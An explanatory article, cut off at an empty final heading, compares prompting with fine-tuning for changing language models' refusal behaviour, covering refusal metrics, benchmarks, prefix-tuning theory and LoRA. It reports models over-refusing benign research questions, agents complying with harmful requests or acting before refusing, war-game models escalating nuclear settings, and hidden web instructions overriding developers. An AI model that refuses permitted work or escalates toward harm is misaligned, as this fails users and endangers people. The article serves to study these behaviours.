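# Fine-tuning versus prompting: what changes a language model's default refusals and safety behaviour

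## What default behaviour is and how refusal is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chat assistants and train most of them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Developers who build products on a model often want to change what it declines. For example, a hospital may need frank answers about drug doses, and a bank may want an assistant that declines any request unrelated to banking.

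Developers usually change a model's default behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting changes the text the model reads at the time of use, without changing the model itself. It usually takes the form of a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which alters the numbers inside the model or, in methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small set of new ones. A common claim is that fine-tuning can change a model's defaults in ways that prompting cannot. Testing this claim requires a precise definition of a default and a reliable way to measure it.

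### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses its context (the system prompt, the conversation and the reply so far) and its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. A setting called temperature divides all the scores before the softmax. Near zero, the most probable token is almost always chosen, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

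The same request can therefore get different replies on different occasions. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with an apology is much more likely to end as a refusal. Prompting changes the token probabilities through the context, and fine-tuning changes them through the weights.

### How training produces refusals

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large amount of text. At this point it does not refuse consistently, and it may answer a dangerous question because an answer is a plausible continuation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it on example requests paired with the replies they want, some of which are refusals. In the last stage, preference or reinforcement training, the model produces replies, people or another model rate them, and training makes the better-rated kinds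 more probable. Raters give low ratings both to help with harmful requests and to needless refusals, so the model's final behaviour depends on how the developer balances the two.

SFT is also the method that developers most often use to change a finished model. For a prompt *x* and a target reply of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, its loss is:

L = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_T−1)]

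Each p is the probability the model currently gives to the correct next token, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss L. The sum covers only the target tokens. Developers normally mask the prompt tokens, so the prompt affects every probability as context but adds nothing to L.

Suppose the target is the three tokens "I can't help", and the model gives 0.5 to "I", 0.2 to "can't" and 0.8 to "help". With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is 2.53. The product of the three probabilities, 0.08, is the chance that the model would begin its reply with exactly these words, and −log 0.08 is also 2.53. Most of the loss comes from "can't", the token where a refusal first differs from an answer beginning "I can". Training also pushes hardest on that token's score, because the push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus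 its probability, which is 0.8 for "can't" and 0.2 for "help". If a few steps raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to 1.31 and the chance of the whole sequence rises to 27%.

The formula makes certain tokens more probable after certain prompts, and it has no term for harm. Researchers need experiments to find out how far this effect extends to prompts that were not among the examples.

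### Default behaviour as a distribution

Default behaviour is what a model does with a request when the context holds no special instruction or example. Since the model draws its tokens at random, this behaviour is a probability distribution over possible replies. The probability of refusal for a request *x*, written r(*x*), is the total probability of the replies that count as refusals. A model "refuses" a request if r(*x*) is close to 1. A tester can only estimate r(*x*) by sending the request repeatedly.

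Testing each request only once can miss requests that a model will sometimes comply with. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from early December 2026 for a test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to decline. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, running as agents with tools in a sealed environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests. The most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of requests.

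The chance that MiniMax's model complies also varies a lot from one request to the next. If every request had the same 44.2% chance on every run, five tries would have produced at least one compliance for about 95% of requests, but the observed figure was 68.3%. The model nearly always declines some requests and nearly always carries out others. An intervention could change the average by changing only how often the model complies with the requests in between.

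### Refusal and false refusal

Testers summarise the distribution with the refusal rate on harmful requests, which should be high, and the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that the model declines), which should be low. Invented counts for three models, each given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, show why a reader needs both rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
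|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 95 | 4 |
| C | 36 | 4 |

A and B do equally well on harmful requests, so testing only those would not show that A would be useless for most work. Testing only harmless requests would not distinguish B from C, even though C helps with most of the harmful ones.

Models that refuse clearly harmful requests equally often can differ widely in how often they refuse benign ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, in sets of three that differed only in the protein and the official risk category of its source organism. Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 both refused every prompt in a separate, clearly harmful set, but Grok refused 3.0% of the benign research questions and Kimi refused 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, 4.7, also both refused every question in the highest risk category, but refusals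 of benign questions rose from 33.3% in 4.6 to 76.6% in 4.7.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, splits the two rates into a part for discrimination and a part for willingness. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count a refused harmful request as a hit, with rate H, and a refused harmless one as a false alarm, with rate FA. Then

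d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. In the invented table, models A and C both have a d′ of 1.39. They differ only in c, which is −0.95 for A and 1.05 for C, so a change that turned A into C would have made the model more permissive without making it any better at telling harmful from harmless. Model B has a d′ of 3.40.

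Three public test sets recur in this research. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to these requests, while HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, presents them directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry. Two HarmBench scores may therefore measure different things, and only the direct version is close to default behaviour. XSTest has 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 are similar prompts that are unsafe. HELM runs it with no system prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry. OR-Bench extends the same idea to about 80,000 prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* entry describes a small released portion with one set of sensitive but harmless prompts and another of toxic ones.

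Models can differ widely on one safety test and barely at all on another. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected HELM scores from October 2025 for six models, which ranged from 0.40 (Grok-4) to 0.98 (GPT-5) on HarmBench but only from 0.95 to 0.99 on XSTest. A test on which every model scores near the top can still show damage from later training, but it can't show much improvement.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

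To calculate any of these rates, a person or program must label each reply. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the common automatic methods: a search for stock phrases, a small classifier trained to spot refusals, and a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

Phrase matching takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and works well on blunt refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that it agreed with a panel of judge models on 97.3% of 150 replies, and all four misses were hedged refusals. It is much less accurate when replies are less formulaic. The phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) missed most soft refusals and labelled under 1% of replies unsafe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) adds that models fresh from pretraining do not reliably use the stock phrases. Relying on these phrases is a particular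 problem in fine-tuning research, because a model that has learned to refuse in different words can be wrongly counted as having stopped refusing.

A classifier has to test for the behaviour being measured. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that one built to detect harmful content will label a refusal of a harmless request "safe", and so will miss the false refusal.

Judge models handle varied wording better, but their instructions differ. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instructs its judge to score each reply from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, and to ignore whether the answer is harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal, so a model trained to give safe completions, which help with the harmless part of a request, would score as refusing. In the RefusalBench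 data, counting hedged, partial answers as refusals raised the refusal rate from 30.2% to 47.3%.

On ordinary replies, judges mostly agree with people. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge matched the human label in 95 of 100 cases. Agreement can vary by language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* measured agreement with native speakers using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement) and found 0.85 or more in most Indian languages but 0.56 in Telugu. Judges did worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared their harmfulness verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts and found that accuracy often fell close to chance. The sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result describes hard cases and probably understates how well judges do on plain requests.

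Automatic graders are checked against human labels, but people also disagree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled replies to the 450 XSTest prompts and disagreed on about 11% of them. In one disputed reply, about bed bugs, the model said it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. Where all three people agreed, a trained classifier matched their label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points in refusal rate between a prompted and a fine-tuned model may therefore be due entirely to grading.

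An agent's written reply may not show whether it complied with a request. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model took an action before eventually refusing.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest broad comparison, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench, with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Its score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type, with more weight on refusal. Without the compliance rate, a model that refused everything would come first. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such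 as bias and political preference.

It also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface programs use to reach it. Many providers run separate filters that can block a request or a reply. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own APIs, so the results include the effects of any filters, but it runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers. A gap between a proprietary and an open-weight model on the index therefore partly reflects the difference between testing a product, with any filters its maker adds, and testing a model alone.

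Content filters can account for much of a refusal rate. On the clearly harmful prompts in RefusalBench, every refusal from Anthropic's models was a content-filter notice. Weidener and colleagues also tried four other system prompts on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three. A filter unaffected by the system prompt would produce that pattern, although models that already refuse nearly everything also have little room to refuse more. A fair comparison of prompting with fine-tuning needs to test the weights without a filter, so that the filter's refusals aren't counted as the model's.

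Across 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly changed willingness to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on discrimination. The three leading proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests largely on open-weight models. Discrimination varied widely between models, which suggests that it depends on training. But those differences reflect each model's entire training, so they are weak evidence of what a short fine-tuning run would do to a finished model. Which of these rates can prompting change, which can further training change, and do the changes last?

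## What a prompt can and cannot change

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the default behaviour returns in full when a developer deletes the system prompt. Strictly speaking, then, no prompt changes a default. The claim that fine-tuning can change defaults that prompting cannot must therefore mean that a fine-tuned model, with nothing special in its context, behaves in a way the original model would not under any prompt, or at least under any prompt a developer could find. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a prompt works inside the model.

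### From prompt tokens to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

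Inside the attention block, three trained matrices turn the vector *x* at each position into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, divided by the square root of the key's length *d*, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

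A_ij = exp(*q*_i · *k*_j / √*d*) / Σ_r exp(*q*_i · *k*_r / √*d*)

*t*_i = Σ_j A_ij *v*_j

This is softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*)V for all positions at once. In a model that generates text, each position gives weight only to itself and earlier positions. A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

Suppose that three tokens of a request have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at the position where the reply begins, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A developer then adds one prompt token in front, with a score of 2.4. Its weight is 0.50, and the other weights fall to 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05, so half of the output comes from the prompt token's value vector. The prompt token's key determines how large that share is.

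The changed output then goes through the MLP and into the next layer, which computes new keys and values from it. After dozens of layers, the effect reaches the scores for the next token. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are the same with or without the prompt. Fine-tuning changes those matrices, or others in the model.

### System prompts, worked examples and the ranking of instructions

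*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) describes the system prompt, the user's message and the reply as a single sequence, which a transformer processes with the same matrices throughout. Chat software marks the boundaries with special tokens, but those tokens give the developer's text authority only if the model has learned to treat them that way.

Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control, so that an instruction hidden in a web page could override the developer's. They proposed a three-level hierarchy and training models to defer to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. They trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training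 LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and makes the training loss depend on how severe a violation is.

How well a system prompt works depends partly on earlier fine-tuning. A model is more likely to keep to a developer's restriction when a user objects if it has been trained on such conflicts. The same kind of training can also teach the model to put its maker's safety rules above the developer's instructions. If a model still refuses a request that the system prompt allows, its maker may have intended this, in which case the refusal is weak evidence about the limits of prompting in general.

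Developers can also put worked examples in the context, which is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. The model turns the examples into keys and values, as it does with any other text, and tends to continue their pattern. This method can do more than copy a format. Petrov and colleagues cite work in which transformers fitted linear models to examples in their context without any change to their weights.

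### Prompts made of trained vectors

A written prompt can use only the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Prompt tuning removes this restriction by putting a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the embedded input. These vectors need not correspond to any words. The developer freezes every weight in the model and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent to make the target replies more probable. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester and colleagues (2021) found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning once models had billions of parameters, and often did better on test data far from the training domain.

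*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced a method that trains a prefix of separate vectors for every layer, using about 0.1% as many parameters as the full model. Performance rose with prefix length, up to 200 vectors for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. Training vectors only at the input layer gave significantly worse results. None of these tasks involved refusal.

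Both methods count as parameter-efficient fine-tuning because they train numbers on examples, but they act on the model only as a prompt does. This makes them useful for finding the limits of prompting. Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the reverse is not true. So if no prefix can do something, no text placed in front of the request can do it either.

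A single trained vector can produce more distinct outputs than a single text token. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they adjusted a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without exhausting the possibilities.

### What a prefix cannot do to attention

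Petrov and colleagues' main result follows from the attention formula in a few lines. Put one prefix vector *s* at position 0. The denominator of every weight gains one term, for the score of the prefix, and the numerators for the content tokens stay the same. Every content weight therefore shrinks by the same factor:

A′_ij = A_ij (1 − A′_i0)

In the example above, the first token of the request had 2.7 times the weight of the second before the developer added a prompt token, and it still does afterwards. Substituting the new weights into the output gives

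*t*′_i = A′_i0 W_V *s* + (1 − A′_i0) *t*_i

where W_V is the matrix that produces values. The new output is a mixture of the old output and the fixed vector W_V *s*. The content affects how much of that vector enters the mixture, but not its direction.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit. The attention score for a pair of tokens, before scaling, is *x*_iᵀH*x*_j, where H combines the query and key matrices. Training can change H to H + ΔH, which can make the third token of the request score higher than the first.

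To test whether this matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple number tasks and then tried to teach them something else. The four tasks in the table are sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each number. The double histogram replaces each number with the number of times it occurs in the list.

| Model and original training | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after training weights |
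|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head: sorting up | Sorting down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| 1 layer, 4 heads: four tasks at random | One of the four on demand | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| 40 layers, 4 heads: same four tasks | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% | Not tested |
| 40 layers, 4 heads: same four tasks | Double histogram | 1% | Not tested |
| 4 layers, 4 heads: same four tasks | Double histogram | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

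A prefix could select a task the model had already learned, or combine two such tasks, but it could not teach a task that needed a new skill. The last row is the fairest of these tests because the prefix and the LoRA adapter had exactly the same number of trained parameters. The adapter changed only the MLPs, not the attention matrices, so its success can't come from rewriting H directly, although changing one layer's MLP does alter what the next layer's attention receives. The test supports the broader point that a trained parameter does more when it can interact with the content than when it can only add to it.

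The equation is exact for a single layer whose inputs stay the same, but the inputs to later layers do change. Write α_i for the weight that position *i* gives to the prefix in the first layer, and μ for W_V *s*. If nothing lies between the two attention blocks, the score between positions *i* and *j* in the second layer becomes

α_iα_j μᵀHμ + α_j(1−α_i) *t*_iᵀHμ + α_i(1−α_j) μᵀH*t*_j + (1−α_i)(1−α_j) *t*_iᵀH*t*_j

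The third term depends on *t*_j, so the prefix can raise some content tokens above others in the next layer. It still can't create a new interaction between *t*_i and *t*_j, because H doesn't change. With an MLP after every block and dozens of layers, the combined effect is much harder to bound, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large models. Their result also may not cover written instructions placed after the content.

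Later theory shows that trained vectors can, in principle, make a transformer approximate a wide range of functions without changing its weights. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, reports a proof that prefixes can make a frozen transformer approximate any continuous function on sequences. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved that the right soft prompt lets even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. They make attention imitate kernel regression, a classical method that predicts an answer by averaging known answers, with more weight on those whose inputs are closer to the query.

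This is compatible with the equation for one prefix vector. With many vectors, the share of attention each gets can vary with the input, so the direction of the bias can vary too. The prompt then works as a lookup table, and the relative attention among content tokens doesn't matter. Petrov and colleagues also describe such tables but consider them unrealistic, because someone who already had the answer to every input would have nothing left to learn. In the prefixes they trained, the split of attention across the prefix vectors hardly changed between inputs. Hsu and Lai's prompts also involve a trade-off between the number of vectors, their size and the width of the model, and users can't type them.

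For refusals, the most relevant result is that a prefix can select among skills a model already has. A chat model already answers some requests and declines others, so a prompt only has to make declining more likely, and the theory doesn't rule this out. This also fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mainly change willingness to refuse, since shifting that willingness in the same direction on every request would leave discrimination roughly unchanged. Teaching the model a distinction it doesn't yet draw should be harder. This prediction extrapolates from toy models to much larger ones, but it is more specific than the general claim that prompts are weak. Petrov and colleagues also conclude that if prompts can only bring out skills a model already has, the success of adversarial prompts suggests that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them.

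### Three meanings of "prompting cannot"

Someone who says that prompting cannot change a behaviour may mean that a few prompts failed, that a systematic search for prompts failed, or that no prompt could succeed. A few failures show only that those particular prompts don't work. A failed systematic search, in which a person or an optimiser generates and scores many candidates, is stronger evidence, especially if the same search succeeds on comparable behaviours. The claim that no prompt could succeed covers every text that fits in the context. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible prompts of just 50 tokens, so only a mathematical argument can cover them all.

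A failed search for a prompt does not show that none exists, unless the search was exhaustive. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a written prompt of limited length will make a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete, and that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. No known method solves all such problems quickly. The proof encodes logic puzzles in a specially built transformer, so it concerns the worst case. Finding a prompt for an ordinary model and task may be much easier.

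Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers by switching between written prompts if prompt length can grow only polynomially with answer length. This doesn't contradict the positive results, which allow trained vectors or a transformer built for the purpose. A written prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the later part of the answer. A prompt very much longer than the answer outweighs the question, and the model tends to give the same reply to any question with the same length and last token.

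These limits matter little for refusals. The first few words of a model's reply usually determine whether it refuses, and a short prompt has the most influence on those words. Developers also don't need prompts that can produce every possible set of answers. There are 2ⁿ possible policies for permitting or denying each of *n* requests, so 50-token prompts cannot express all of them once *n* passes about 750. But a bank that wants its assistant to decline everything unrelated to banking needs only one of those policies, and can state it in a sentence.

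Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive a related limit from probability theory. They treat a model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities over the tasks in its pretraining data and updates them as it reads. A prompt is evidence about which task is at hand. It can make an unlikely task probable, but under Bayes' rule it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some target tasks can be achieved only by changing the weights. It is hard to know which behaviours of a large model fall into that group, since pretraining data includes people refusing, complying, bargaining and following rules of nearly every kind.

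One prompt that reliably changes a given behaviour is enough to refute the claim that no prompt can. The claim is much harder to prove, because even after a thousand prompts have failed, an untested one might work.

### What a fair comparison with fine-tuning needs

Researchers who compare fine-tuning with prompting should give both methods the same data. If the fine-tuned model trains on 500 labelled decisions, the prompted model should have them too, either as worked examples in its context or as material for choosing between candidate prompts. Otherwise the experiment compares having examples with not having them. The training set may be too large for the context window, which is a disadvantage of prompting, and researchers should report it separately.

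A fair comparison should also put similar effort into both methods, measured in computing time or hours of work. People who fine-tune commonly train several times with different settings and keep the best result, but they often compare it with a single draft of a prompt. They should revise the prompt in response to its failures, just as training revises the weights.

Both models then need the same test, with the same requests, grader, temperature and content filters. The test should include harmless requests and use held-out data for prompts as well as for fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed to trust a prompt's score grows in proportion to the prompt's length if the developer can choose any prompt after seeing the examples. For prompts of up to 50 tokens and a 32,000-token vocabulary, their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 430,000 examples to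 guarantee an error below ten percentage points with 95% confidence. For a prompt fixed in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about 185. A developer who chooses the prompt using one set of requests and tests it on another needs only the smaller number.

None of the experiments described below meets this standard, because none was designed to compare prompting with fine-tuning. They show how much particular prompts changed the behaviour of particular models.

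### Prompts that fell short

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can explain their own behaviour. The study needed cases where a system prompt changed whether Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, refused a request. GPT-5 wrote system prompts that gave the user a role, such as a helper at a children's homework club (to encourage refusal) or a certified sex education teacher (to encourage compliance). The more than 23,000 training requests came from two sets, one of harmless questions that tend to trigger false refusals and one of harmful questions. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

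Refusals were highly stable across the system prompts, which so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the trained model never learned to predict that change. Guo and colleagues attribute this stability to safety training. Further training, however, did change the same model's behaviour on the refusal task. It drifted when they added either blunt refusals or ordinary web text to the training data, even though the loss penalised departures from its original behaviour.

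That is weak evidence that fine-tuning succeeds where prompting fails, because the comparison was far from equal. The system prompts described the user but did not tell the model to refuse anything, and nobody revised them when they failed. The measure of drift counted changes in either direction, so it does not show that training produced a behaviour anyone wanted. The system prompts that Weidener and colleagues tried changed refusal rates substantially in three of five models. The stability in Qwen3-8B therefore shows only that a few role descriptions failed to change that model's behaviour.

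Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, tested how prompts affect a decision made in the middle of a long task. They used games of Civilization V, a strategy game, that language models had played against each other. Each model controlled dozens of settings, including its authorisation for nuclear weapons, which ranged from 0 (never) to 100 (whenever tactical conditions allow) and started at 50. They picked 130 episodes in which a model had raised this setting by at least 10 points or set it to 80 or more. They rewound each game to just before that decision and had 13 models make it again, three times under each of eight conditions.

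The conditions combined three changes to the prompt. One asked the model to consider the ethical impact of its decisions and named the harm that nuclear weapons do to civilians. Another removed the written reasons for the previous turn's decisions, which often came from a different model. The last presented the game as real, with real consequences. On average, the ethical prompt lowered the setting by 9.5 points, and removing the earlier reasons lowered it by 7.1. Presenting the game as real had no reliable effect alone, but in Gemini 3.5 Flash it shrank the ethical prompt's average reduction from 22.5 points to 3.1. Gemma 4 and MiniMax M2.7 responded only to the removal of the earlier reasons.

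Chen and colleagues conclude that no prompt or combination of prompts reliably eliminated escalation, and they advise against relying on such prompts as safeguards. They used a strict criterion, counting a single episode in which the setting rose as a failure. With the original prompt, models raised the setting by only 0.4 to 7.4 points on average, so a fall of 9.5 points more than offset the typical rise. The prompts therefore worked on average, but they did not prevent every escalation. Chen and colleagues recommend training instead, but they did not test a fine-tuned model, so the experiment does not show that one would have passed.

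The records of the models' reasoning suggest why the ethical prompt sometimes failed. With that prompt alone, only 27.7% of the records contained explicitly ethical terms. When a model treated the prompt as an order or a constraint, it tended to lower the setting, but merely acknowledging the prompt didn't help. The added text also made up less than 1% of a context of about 50,000 tokens. If every token scored equally in attention, that text would receive less than 1% of the weight, so a short instruction has to score far above average to have much effect.

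The wording mattered too. Chen and colleagues added the sentence about nuclear harm because a general request to consider ethics had little effect in a pilot. If they had stopped at the pilot, they could have reported that ethical prompting does not work.

### Context that moved decisions

A much simpler war game gave a larger effect. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 (for example, opening peace talks) to 60 (a nuclear attack). Each version of the experiment added fewer than 50 words to a user prompt of about 1,800 words and was run ten times.

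The unmodified prompt gave an average escalation score of 6.37. Adding a short summary of research on how conflicts escalate lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write down private thoughts about balancing its goals against the risks lowered it by 28%, to 4.61, and asking for thoughts about de-escalation lowered it by 57%, to 2.76. Unlike the summary, these two prompts made the model write text before it acted, much as chain-of-thought prompting does, and that text became part of the context for its decision.

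Temperature alone had almost as large an effect as the best prompt. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48%, so comparing prompting with fine-tuning at different temperatures could show a large difference caused only by temperature. Nuclear attacks disappeared under the de-escalation prompt, but the original rate was 0.08 per nation in each run, or about six attacks in all, too few to show that the prompt prevents them. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Its behaviour may also have been easier to change than that of a model with strongly trained defaults.

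Context can still change the decisions of a strongly trained model. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 frontier models and found that a record of earlier actions, combined with the instructions around it, could reverse choices that several of the most capable models otherwise almost always made.

Worked examples have had less consistent results. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a game that people had already played. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to uncover what is in them. Some rounds include a nudge, such as a basket offered as the default. The researchers compared the models with people, first without examples and then with 12 human-played games in the context.

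A statistic running from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones measured how closely the models matched people in the number of cells they uncovered before choosing. In the game with a default basket, GPT-4o started above 0.7 and fell to 0.34 or below with the examples, while several other models stayed between 0.44 and 0.61. In the version where the game suggests a basket, the examples again moved GPT-4o closer to human behaviour, but they moved Gemini 1.5 Pro further away, from 0.17 to at least 0.34.

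Neither the examples nor asking the models to reason step by step eliminated their oversensitivity to nudges. For the default basket, this is a weak test of what examples can do. Six of the 12 games had no nudge, and in the other six the human player accepted the default three times and declined it three times, so the examples did not consistently demonstrate resisting defaults. Accepting was usually a good choice anyway, since people earned about 175 points with a default on offer and 161 without. Cherep and colleagues tested only a few of the possible prompts and examples, a space they describe as intractable. A better test would use games in which players turned down bad defaults and accepted good ones. The same games could also be used to fine-tune a model.

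## How low-rank adaptation and related methods work

Fine-tuning changes a model's weight matrices, while prompting leaves them unchanged. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model and produces a complete new copy for each purpose. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), working at Microsoft with the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction alongside them. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), has since become the standard way to fine-tune large models, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), so comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning often use LoRA as the fine-tuning method.

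### The low-rank update

A weight matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns turns an input vector *x* of length *k* into an output W₀*x* of length *d*. Fine-tuning replaces W₀ with W₀ + ΔW. In full fine-tuning, ΔW can be any matrix of that shape. LoRA restricts it to the product of two thin matrices, multiplied by a constant:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W*x* = W₀*x* + (α/r)B(A*x*)

B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. Matrix A reduces the input to *r* numbers, and B then expands them into a correction of length *d*.

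The product is also a sum of *r* terms, BA = *b*₁*a*₁ᵀ + … + *b*_r *a*_rᵀ, where *a*_i is a row of A and *b*_i is a column of B. Each term adds the vector *b*_i to the output in proportion to the dot product of *a*_i with the input. A rank-16 adapter can therefore change the output of one matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

Before training, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so training starts from exactly the original behaviour. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight. The chain rule gives

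gradient for B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

B is zero at the first step, so the gradient for A is zero and only B changes. A starts to change at the second step. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never change. Gradients still pass back through W₀ to reach adapters in earlier layers, but the optimiser never updates W₀.

The factor α/r sets the strength of the correction. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that dividing by *r* turns the sum of *r* terms into an average, so the expected size of the first update is the same at every rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not change it afterwards, because changing α has much the same effect as changing the learning rate under Adam, the usual optimiser. The choice of α matters more at high ranks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*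 (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained rank-256 adapters on programming problems and found that an α of 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried.

A developer also chooses which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually those for queries and values. When they tested GPT-3 on translating questions into database queries, it scored 73.7% with rank-4 adapters on both the query and value matrices, and 70.4% with rank-8 adapters on the query matrices alone, for the same number of trained parameters. Thinking Machines, an AI company, later found that in Llama-3.1-8B, rank-128 adapters on the MLPs alone did better than rank-256 adapters on attention alone, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. So if an attention-only adapter fails to change a model's refusals, an adapter on the MLPs may still change them.

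### What the restriction saves

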